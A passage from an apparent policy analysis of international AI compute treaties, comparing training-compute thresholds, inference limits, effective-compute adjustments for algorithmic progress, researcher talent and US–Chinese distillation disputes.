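Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Training computation is relatively easy to define, and developers can estimate it in advance. The ban starts slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the draft gives for DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. Since no one knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, the drafters chose a cautious figure that leaves some room for better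 algorithms.

The other two limits have more practical origins. Sixteen H100s working efficiently would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to pass that level by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. The same chips would need two years to reach 10^24, and the draft puts any larger group of chips under monitoring. The limit on further training deals with the 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published many of these for anyone to download, so governments cannot stop people from running them, but the drafters think governments can stop large modifications.

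Other proposals make a similar case for compute but choose very different numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an indirect but objective proxy for risk that lets governments act early. Its ban starts at 10^25 FLOP, according to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Two other proposals in the comparison set the ban at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's figure. They also cap processing speed, one at 10^19 operations a second and the other at 10^20, roughly the rated speeds of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At the lower cap, a run would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so that cap would be the tighter limit in practice.

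The level of a compute ceiling matters for parity because it determines which country the ceiling constrains. Both the United States and China can easily exceed 10^24 FLOP, so MIRI's ban at that level would stop both. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would need almost ten months to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a ceiling that high would mainly constrain the country with the larger clusters.

### Equal permission, unequal totals

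MIRI's draft gives the two leading powers the same rights. Any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. But a ceiling on the size of each run does not limit the number of runs. Suppose again that country A has 10 million H100e and country B has 2 million. If each used all its chips for training at 40% utilisation, A could complete about 340 runs of 10^24 FLOP a day and B about 70, a five-to-one gap despite their equal rights.

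Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent. It capped each American and Soviet underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of larger warheads without making the two arsenals equal. If the danger comes from the single largest training run, as MIRI believes, rivals can tolerate differences in total compute. But a government that fears its rival's overall strength will want more than a cap on each run.

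The ceiling would also preserve some of America's existing advantage. American companies could keep running the large models they had already trained, while a Chinese company that had not yet trained a model that large could no longer legally do so. The drafters nonetheless list the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks, presumably because the United States would give up the chance to extend it. Both descriptions are accurate, and each government would probably stress the one that made its own sacrifice look larger.

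### Ways around a limit on training

Any fixed limit weakens as better algorithms get more from the same computation. Even without such gains, developers can improve a model in several ways while staying below the limit.

Reinforcement learning usually follows the initial training on text. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes successful behaviour more likely. MIRI's draft counts this as training, so a developer could not avoid the limit by moving computation into the later stage. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, 1% is 3 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the draft's limit of 10^23 for existing models. For a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 3 × 10^24, which is over the limit and would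 be illegal. The draft would therefore restrict changes to the largest models much more than changes to smaller ones.

Reinforcement learning could also make training harder to recognise. MIRI's drafters note that training in 2025 needed much faster links between chips than inference did, so inspectors could fit slow cables to confine a data centre to inference. But in much of reinforcement learning the model is attempting tasks, which is inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that reinforcement learning also needs fewer updates between machines. Slow cables would therefore probably hinder it less than other training.

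A developer could also spread one run over many sites. Sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred such groups would need about a week if they could work together without losing efficiency. Defending a similar regime against this objection in *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower their permitted size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Barnett concedes that smaller permitted clusters would make tracking more intrusive and that skilled adversaries might disguise the transfers. MIRI's draft would also ban research on distributed training, but companies are already publishing such research.

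The hardest objection concerns inference, the computation a model uses while answering. A model can perform better without further training if it produces a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or generates many answers and picks the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* argues that any measure of performance should include inference, because developers can substitute training compute for inference compute and vice versa. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing laws based on training thresholds and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference.

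Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of inference may require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. If smaller clusters are enough, governments would have to monitor inference too, which Barnett thinks would be much harder. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett sees these difficulties as a reason to limit training before a dangerous model exists.

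That reply works only if existing models are safe to run freely. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems did not obviously seem able to speed the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgment is harder to defend now. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) describes AI as increasingly useful in AI research and already speeding it up. If that help is substantial, then by MIRI's reasoning a treaty signed today would have to control inference as well as training, which would make it much more intrusive than the one MIRI's researchers drafted in 2025.

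### Nine times the workforce

A limit on training does not restrict the chips that run finished models, and some analysts think those chips give America its main advantage. RAND compares AI systems to remote workers. A country with ten times the computing power can employ about ten times as many, in fields from drug discovery to logistics.

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, puts the American advantage in compute at 9 to 1 and draws the same conclusion. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several AI defenders against each Chinese attacker. The gap could be wider if both countries use the same amount of compute for research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If each uses 0.5 for research, China has 0.5 left for deployment and the United States has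 8.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes that American companies don't duplicate each other's research. If five competing companies each used 0.5 for research, 6.5 would remain, and the ratio would be 13 to 1.

The comparison with a workforce rests on a simple calculation:

number of AI workers = compute used for inference ÷ compute per worker.

Nine times the compute gives nine times the AI workers only if both countries devote the same share of their compute to inference and their models need the same amount of computation for the same job. If American models needed three times as much as Chinese models, the advantage would fall to three to one, although each American worker might be better. The nine-to-one compute ratio is also uncertain. RAND's text puts it at roughly ten to one, but its chart shows the United States with 77% of the world's compute and China with 12%, a ratio of about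 six to one.

Estimates of actual use support the claim that the gap is large. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's computing power at about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. It also reports that OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between inference and research and development, so inference's share would be about 870,000 H100e. Corvino estimated that all of China's known inference needed about 431,000. The methods differ, and Corvino's figure is a minimum, but OpenAI alone may have been using more chips to serve its customers than China needed for all its known inference.

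RAND and Parrack both want Washington to keep and use its advantage in compute, and neither proposes a treaty limit on deployed AI. But if they are right that most of this advantage lies in running deployed AI, a limit on training alone would leave most of it in place, and Beijing would have good reason to ask for a limit on inference too.

Negotiators would then have to decide which uses to count. In ChinaTalk's breakdown of China's 237,000 H100e of continuous inference work, business customers account for about 50,000 and the recommendation systems of shopping and video apps for 30,000. Some 300 million occasional users together need only about 1,000. Surveillance, military and industrial systems take about 45,000 in total, though Corvino is least confident in this figure. A limit on total inference would treat shopping recommendations and military systems alike, and outsiders would have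 the most difficulty estimating the uses that a rival fears most.

### Memory speed and inference

As the H20 showed, H100 equivalents are a poor guide to how much inference a country can run. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory. When it serves one user at a time, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its maximum speed as roughly

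tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model in memory.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 35 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most about 96 tokens a second. The H20 has faster memory and could produce up to about 114.

The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users together, because it can read the parameters once for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates the cost of serving a model from arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, and network bandwidth and delays between chips. An H20 might count as anything from 0.15 to 1.2 H100s, depending on the work.

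China's total depends heavily on how its chips are converted into B300e. One forecast valued the chips China would acquire in 2026 at 320,000 B300e for training but 670,000 for inference. Pilz and Khan put the American lead in memory bandwidth at only about 6 to 1, so a ninefold advantage in AI workers is probably too high an estimate for work that depends on memory speed. If a treaty on inference set equal ceilings, China would presumably want it to use arithmetic speed, which makes China's own stock look small. It would presumably prefer memory bandwidth if the treaty froze the existing ratio, because that would give it a larger share.

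Whatever the unit, a count of deployed AI can change quickly, because the same chips can train models or run them. Corvino assumed that China's training clusters are active for about four months a year and that some switch to inference between runs. If all 128,000 H100e in that estimate switched, China's inference capacity would rise by about 30% without any new chips. The reverse switch worries a rival more, because chips that serve customers today could join a training run soon after a government abandoned an agreement, although old or scattered chips would be of limited use for the largest runs.

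### Fixing shares of compute

A rule could instead set the share of computing power that each developer uses for each purpose. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed such a rule for American companies. Each would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would remain for making AI more capable. Raising the customer minimum to 100% would amount to a pause in AI development.

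The publication requirement is there because safety research is hard to tell from capabilities work. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors. The allowance would still improve its models somewhat, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts treat that improvement as equivalent to another 5% of compute. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the customers are genuine. Without that check, a company could hire an outside firm to generate training data on the company's chips and then buy the data back. The proposal therefore bans companies from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on customers' data.

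The group says its proposals would be broadly similar between states, but equal percentages would not produce equal amounts. For countries A and B they would mean:

| Use | Share | Country A (H100e) | Country B (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 70% | 7 million | 1.4 million |
| Published safety research | 25% | 2.5 million | 500,000 |
| Improving AI | 5% | 500,000 | 100,000 |

Country A would keep its five-to-one advantage in every row. Negotiators could give both countries the same amount for improving AI, 100,000 H100e each, by allowing B 5% and A only 1%. A might accept this if it valued its deployed AI more than its research, which is close to Parrack's view of American interests. But A's deployed AI would then grow even larger.

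Capping research at a share of a company's chips also doesn't limit growth in the computing power available for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, 5% of a company's chips would match the computing power of its whole original stock in a little over two years. A treaty meant to hold research down would also need to cap total chips or lower the share every year.

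Verification would be harder between states than within one. The AI Futures Project thinks the US and China would struggle to agree on auditors and would need equipment such as taps on data-centre networks, because a government has more ways to cheat than a company. A government would also have more to gain by leaving the agreement. It could raise the share of its compute used to improve AI from 5% to 100%, a twentyfold increase, as fast as it could reassign the chips. The group warns that a large stock of chips held back from research could drive very rapid progress after an agreement collapsed.

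A minimum for customers would also not reassure a government that mainly fears deployed AI. Unless the treaty excluded armed forces and intelligence agencies, they could be customers, and a country could meet the 70% rule by running more AI for them. A government with that fear would want a maximum on deployed AI, whereas the AI Futures Project proposes a minimum.

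## Adjusting compute for better algorithms

A limit on training compute applies equally to efficient and wasteful runs. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying the compute used by an efficiency factor. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this factor as how many times as much compute a reference method would need to reach the same result. Suppose two countries each use 10^25 FLOP to train a model, but one country's methods need only a third as much compute as the other's. If the less efficient country's methods are the reference, the more efficient country has a factor of 3 and effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, while its rival's effective compute is 10^25 FLOP.

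Supporters of the adjustment can point to how fast algorithms improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by at least 3. Multiplied together, these imply that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. If that is right, a count of hardware misses a large part of what makes each year's models better. A country that cannot buy enough chips would most likely look for methods that need fewer of them, and a hardware count would miss that progress too.

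### Estimating the factor

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. A model's error falls in a regular way as its number of parameters (N) and its amount of training data (D) grow. The researchers assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data count for more as the years pass:

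error = A / (N × e^(g × years))^α + B / (D × e^(h × years))^β.

Fitting the constants to the data gave values for g and h, which measure the speed of progress. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. By this method, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Those figures show how much the adjustment could matter between rivals. If one country's methods are some months ahead, then

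effective ratio = hardware ratio × 2^(months ahead ÷ halving time).

Parrack's ratio of American to Chinese hardware is 9 to 1. If both countries devote the same share to training and American methods are six months ahead, the ratio becomes about 12 to 1 with a halving time of 14 months, 15 to 1 with 8 months, and 21 to 1 with 5 months. If China's methods were six months ahead instead, the American lead would shrink to between 7 to 1 and 4 to 1. At the central estimate of 8 months, China's methods would need to be about 25 months ahead to cancel the hardware gap.

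Later work has widened the range. Epoch AI reports that recalculating the 2024 estimate with updated data gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, compared with about 2 to 6 times originally. Parker Whitfill, a researcher who has made similar estimates, argued that the original method could be wrong by up to a factor of nine because it assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

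Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead of text prediction. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models, and then assumed that

score = k × log(training compute) + b.

Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family used one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20. Across all three families the range is 1 to 50.

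MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. For each level of capability, Aaron Scher tracked the model that reached it with the least training compute, and found that the compute required fell by a factor of 16 per year by one way of averaging and 60 by another. Scher calls this catch-up progress because it measures how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. A follower can learn from the leader's publications and train on its outputs, but neither helps anyone reach a new level first. The catch-up rate is therefore relevant to how soon China could match an existing American model, but it probably exaggerates the advantage of a leader with newer methods.

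Experiments give much lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model design by a factor of 3.7. The combined gain was 1.57 times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examined a public contest to train a small model to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight H100s. Competitors could change the method but not the data or the size of the model, and progress was about 1.6 times a year.

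Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and arrived at about 2.5 times a year, while noting that sources differ by an order of magnitude. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, made a best guess in February 2026 of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The last column below applies each central estimate to the same 9 to 1 hardware ratio and six-month lead in methods:

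| Source | Basis | Fall in compute needed per year | Effective ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 15 to 1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 22 to 1 |
| MIRI | Least compute at each capability level | 16 to 60 times | 36 to 1, up to 70 to 1 |
| Patel and Han | Small training experiments | 1.6 times | 11 to 1 |
| Gundlach | Speed contest | 1.6 times | 11 to 1 |
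| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 2.5 times | 14 to 1 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature | 10 times | 28 to 1 |

Some of this disagreement arises because the low figures cover only the initial training on text, while the high ones include some gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning. A treaty's drafters could settle which stages to include. But too few companies publish their training compute for researchers to estimate the gains from later stages well, so a definition that included those stages would rest on weaker evidence.

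### The factor changes with the size of the run

All these estimates express progress as one number, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied. When they removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time, they found that most saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

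Two algorithmic changes improved efficiency more as training runs grew. The first was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the typical large runs of 2023 put the figure at 352 times. The second was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it, which multiplied efficiency by another 3.7 at that scale. Smaller improvements brought the total gain to 3,360 times, and the two changes accounted for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

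Gundlach and colleagues conclude that measured growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on the model used for comparison. The efficiency of a series of ever-larger modern transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. The same series has a constant twofold advantage over a slightly simpler transformer, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero.

The choice of reference method would affect a comparison between countries even if both used identical methods. Suppose country A's training run uses nine times as much compute as country B's. Measured against an old method that scales badly, A's run might have an efficiency factor of 200 and B's a factor of 100, so A's effective compute would be 18 times B's. Measured against a modern method, both might have a factor of 2, and the ratio would stay at 9 to 1. If a treaty set a common ceiling, the country with more hardware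 would want the modern reference, because its own programme would look smaller.

The experiments used very small models. Epoch AI points out that they stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP require extrapolating by a factor of 100,000. Some improvements may also help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suspect this is true of careful data selection, because large models have room to absorb poorer material. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data that researchers still need. Without these estimates, negotiators could not say with much confidence how a factor measured on a small run applies to a large one.

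### What DeepSeek's efficiency was worth

The adjustment also depends on the task. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by the whole industry was worth 7.5 times as much compute on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but 11 times on a mathematics test. Individual models differed more. Even after allowing for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th on the broad test, and 186 times as efficiently on the mathematics test. A single adjustment factor for a whole country would have to average over these differences.

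DeepSeek shows how hard it would be to agree on even one developer's factor. Its reasoning model R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, apparently with less training compute. DeepSeek may have had unusually good methods, and it did make real advances. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge counts its new attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones, among the bigger design changes that large laboratories had recently adopted. Epoch AI finds the catch-up less surprising, because if the whole field's methods improve several times a year, a company that trains a few months later needs much less compute, especially if it also uses distillation.

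Mertens and colleagues' results do not settle the matter. Across all the models in their sample, they estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did. This was the lowest figure among the ten companies they studied individually, and it was statistically hard to distinguish from no advantage. The full-sample coefficients imply that DeepSeek was about half as efficient as Meta, but the coefficients for major developers' larger models imply that it was about seven times as efficient. The study also leaves out reasoning models such as R1 and o1 and relies on outside estimates of training compute for large proprietary models.

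Disagreement about what to count would add to the problem. Suppose that DeepSeek's V3 model had matched an American model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's disclosed chip-hours would then support any of these factors:

| What counts as DeepSeek's compute | Total (FLOP) | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed hours at 30% utilisation | 3.0 × 10^24 | 10 |
| Disclosed hours at 45% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^24 | 6.7 |
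| The same, plus half again for possible under-reporting | 6.8 × 10^24 | 4.4 |
| The same, plus a fifth of the American model's compute for distillation | 12.8 × 10^24 | 2.4 |

The last row is the most contentious. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities using 3% of the compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. Epoch AI warns that the concept of effective compute partly breaks down here, because distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability without giving access to a higher one. A factor of 10 gained through distillation would therefore overstate DeepSeek's ability to overtake its rivals.

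A treaty could reverse the positions the two governments take in public on algorithmic efficiency. Chinese laboratories now gain from looking efficient. But under a common ceiling on effective compute, a laboratory's permitted training compute would be the ceiling divided by its efficiency factor. If the ceiling were 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 10 would limit DeepSeek to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while a factor of 2.4 would allow it more than four times as much. China would then have reason to play down DeepSeek's efficiency, and the United States would have reason to insist on it.

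Inspectors could settle the argument only by examining the training code and data, which laboratories guard as trade secrets. The inspectors would also learn how to copy the methods, so a country that proved its methods were better would lose its advantage. A sealed test, in which each laboratory trains a small model on identical hardware, would reveal less. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a small test could miss the improvements that matter most in large runs. A laboratory that wanted a low factor could also enter an inferior method.

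### Agreeing on a number

Negotiators could set the factor by agreement instead of trying to measure it. American naval negotiators attempted something similar in 1929 with a formula that adjusted a cruiser's tonnage for its age and guns. An AI treaty might count one American FLOP as 1.5 Chinese FLOP for five years. With a ceiling of 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP, American training runs would have to stop at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and Chinese runs at 3 × 10^25. Because the treaty would set the factor, inspectors would only have to check how much computation each run used.

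A fixed factor makes no difference if the two countries freeze their existing ratio, because multiplying one side's present and future compute by 1.5 leaves the permitted growth unchanged. It matters if parity means equal totals or equal ceilings, because it then handicaps the side with better algorithms. The United States would probably accept such a handicap only in return for something else.

A fixed factor stays accurate as long as both countries' methods improve at the same rate, however fast. If American methods improved threefold a year and Chinese methods twofold, the factor would be off by 1.5 times after one year and 3.4 times after three. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so restricting chips may also slow progress in methods and, with it, this drift. Progress also depends on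 the people who devise the methods, and a fixed factor would encourage both governments to assign more of them to improving methods, because the treaty would not count those improvements.

The faster algorithms improve, the faster a fixed compute ceiling weakens, even if the two sides stay level. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers could get the same capability from less than 4 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. At a tenfold annual gain, they would need only 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft requires any monitoring. The draft would therefore let the parties change the limits later, and would also ban some research into better algorithms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would adjust the threshold when a new model matches earlier performance with less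 compute.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that regulators in the European Union and the United States already have the authority to adjust their own compute thresholds. If rival states shared a threshold, every revision would reopen the argument over tasks and reference methods. They could avoid this by agreeing on a schedule at the start, such as a ceiling that falls by two-thirds each year, but it could turn out to be far too strict or too loose.

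Mertens and colleagues provide some support for using a rough factor, or none. They attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of training compute. Over the period they studied, the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress in methods. If governments mainly fear that a rival will build the most capable model, raw compute may be a close enough measure. However, this evidence is dated. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

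Raw compute is a much worse guide to who can reach a fixed level of ability. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold over the period. If a treaty aimed to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, an adjustment factor fixed for five years could be badly out of date before its first review.

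## Researchers, data and know-how

Two countries with identical chips can produce very different models, because one country's laboratories may be much better at deciding what to train, gathering data and noticing when a run is going wrong. Effective compute reflects these differences only afterwards, in how well the finished models perform. Critics of hardware counts point instead to the inputs behind the differences, which are skilled researchers, training data and unwritten practical knowledge. If these inputs decide what the hardware yields, a treaty that equalised chips could leave the two sides far from equal.

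### Where the researchers are

The best-known count of top AI researchers samples the authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, give its results for two years:

| Share of sampled authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Working at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
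| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from China | 29% | Nearly half |

The American lead fell from more than 5:1 to 1.5:1 in three years, and the later figures are now four years old. Many of the researchers in America are Chinese. Of the researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 of these Chinese-educated researchers six years later and found that 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to China and three had gone elsewhere. A treaty that counted researchers would have to choose whether to count them by location or nationality, much as a treaty on chips must decide which state a rented chip counts towards.

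Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, in a June 2026 study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, looked at the careers of the 356 people who signed DeepSeek's seven main papers. They had affiliation data for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on the other 85, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%, but even the lower figure shows that China can train many of its leading researchers at home. Foreign experience may matter more in the core team, where only 10 of the 31 people who signed all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with any American affiliation were the most cited, and most of them now work in China.

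A headcount gives everyone the same weight, so Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, counts the same as each of the other nine returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's data. Weighting people by citations can also mislead. The median DeepSeek author's citations rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers took up DeepSeek's results, and the authors can hardly have become almost three times as able. Averages hide how talent is spread. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* reports that DeepSeek's core team has uniformly strong citation records, while at OpenAI a few individuals stand out. Counts based on papers also miss people whose employers keep their work secret, probably including many at the most advanced laboratories.

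Chips also influence where researchers go. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, thinks China has more researchers but higher salaries and better access to compute draw many of them to America. If he is right, a treaty that equalized the two countries' chips would also give Chinese researchers less reason to move to America.

### Four sources of data

Both countries' laboratories can collect text from the public internet, but it is finite and they have already used much of it. Private data, such as a company's own code or a publisher's archive, is available only to its owner and those who can buy it. Laboratories also pay specialists to write example answers and build practice tasks. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's industry for this work as underdeveloped compared with American suppliers such as Scale AI and Mechanize.

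The remaining source of data is records of users' sessions, which can show details such as which suggested code a programmer kept and which they rewrote. A company with more users can collect more of these records, but privacy promises limit what it may do with them. Amazon, for example, tells its cloud customers that it does not share their prompts or the models' replies with the models' developers. The number of users is therefore a poor guide to how much data a laboratory has.

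Counting tokens doesn't help much either. Patel and Han found in their experiments that better data saved more compute than better model design, and a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a lot. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 came to 6.4 billion tokens. That is about 0.01% of the 50 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a large training run, so these examples would barely change a token count made under a treaty.

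### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Some of what researchers at a good laboratory know is only in their heads. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, as opposed to explicit knowledge, which can be passed on in a document or computer file. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used weapons designers' recollections and the history of how the bomb spread between countries to conclude that tacit knowledge was crucial to making nuclear weapons. They argued that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, and a country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

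The Soviet bomb project gives this argument some support. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, yet the first Soviet test came only in 1949, though much of that time went into finding uranium and producing plutonium. An American experiment in the 1960s also suggests that newcomers can learn a great deal from published sources. According to Nautilus, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified material, and they succeeded. They did not have to build it, however, and tacit knowledge probably matters most in construction.

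Tacit knowledge probably slows a new competitor less in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. AI training does resemble bomb design in that the largest runs cost too much to repeat often, so few people have learned to judge which results from small trials will hold up in a big one. But AI researchers can run small experiments every day, while bomb designers could test only rarely. Much of what AI researchers learn also ends up in code, which anyone who obtains it can copy exactly. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, learned to train leading models within about two years, and perhaps half of its staff had never worked abroad.

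AI know-how might also fade more slowly than nuclear weapons know-how. A halt of the kind MIRI proposes could stop researchers from passing their skills to the next generation, as MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined for bomb designers. But today's models can already write and explain training code, so some of the know-how would survive in the models.

### How know-how crosses borders

These inputs reach a rival in several ways, each of which carries something different:

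| Channel | What the rival gains | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Practical judgement | The former employer's code and data |
| Publication | Methods that worked | Failed experiments, private data |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | A working model to run or modify | The training data and full recipe |
| Theft | Code, or the model file itself | The team that made it |
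| Distillation | A stronger model's answers | The model file and the methods behind it |

Know-how flows in both directions between the United States and China. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open-weight models.

Distillation can help at several stages of training. CNAS explains that a developer may use the stronger model's answers as examples, or get it to write out its reasoning and train on that. The developer may also have the stronger model clean existing data or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters more as tasks get harder, because checking whether a model has correctly converted a whole program to another language requires a very capable model. Once one company releases an open-weight model improved this way, others can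 distil from it without contacting the American laboratory.

### The dispute over distillation

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models. It traced the accounts through network addresses, the details attached to requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. If every exchange was about the same length, that implies:

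| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 122 to 325 billion |

A third of the total would be 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, not orders of magnitude more, as CNAS argues. DeepSeek's share is smaller than the R1 data. On these figures, the case that distillation mattered is much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, but the figures cover only what Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek also used Claude as a grader.

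None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Then in June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

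Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee posting on X but not speaking for the company, gave the most specific reply. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new model in 15 days would be a world record. The dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. They don't rule out earlier use of older Claude models or late fine-tuning on Fable. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outside experts objected more broadly that the American officials had offered no evidence.

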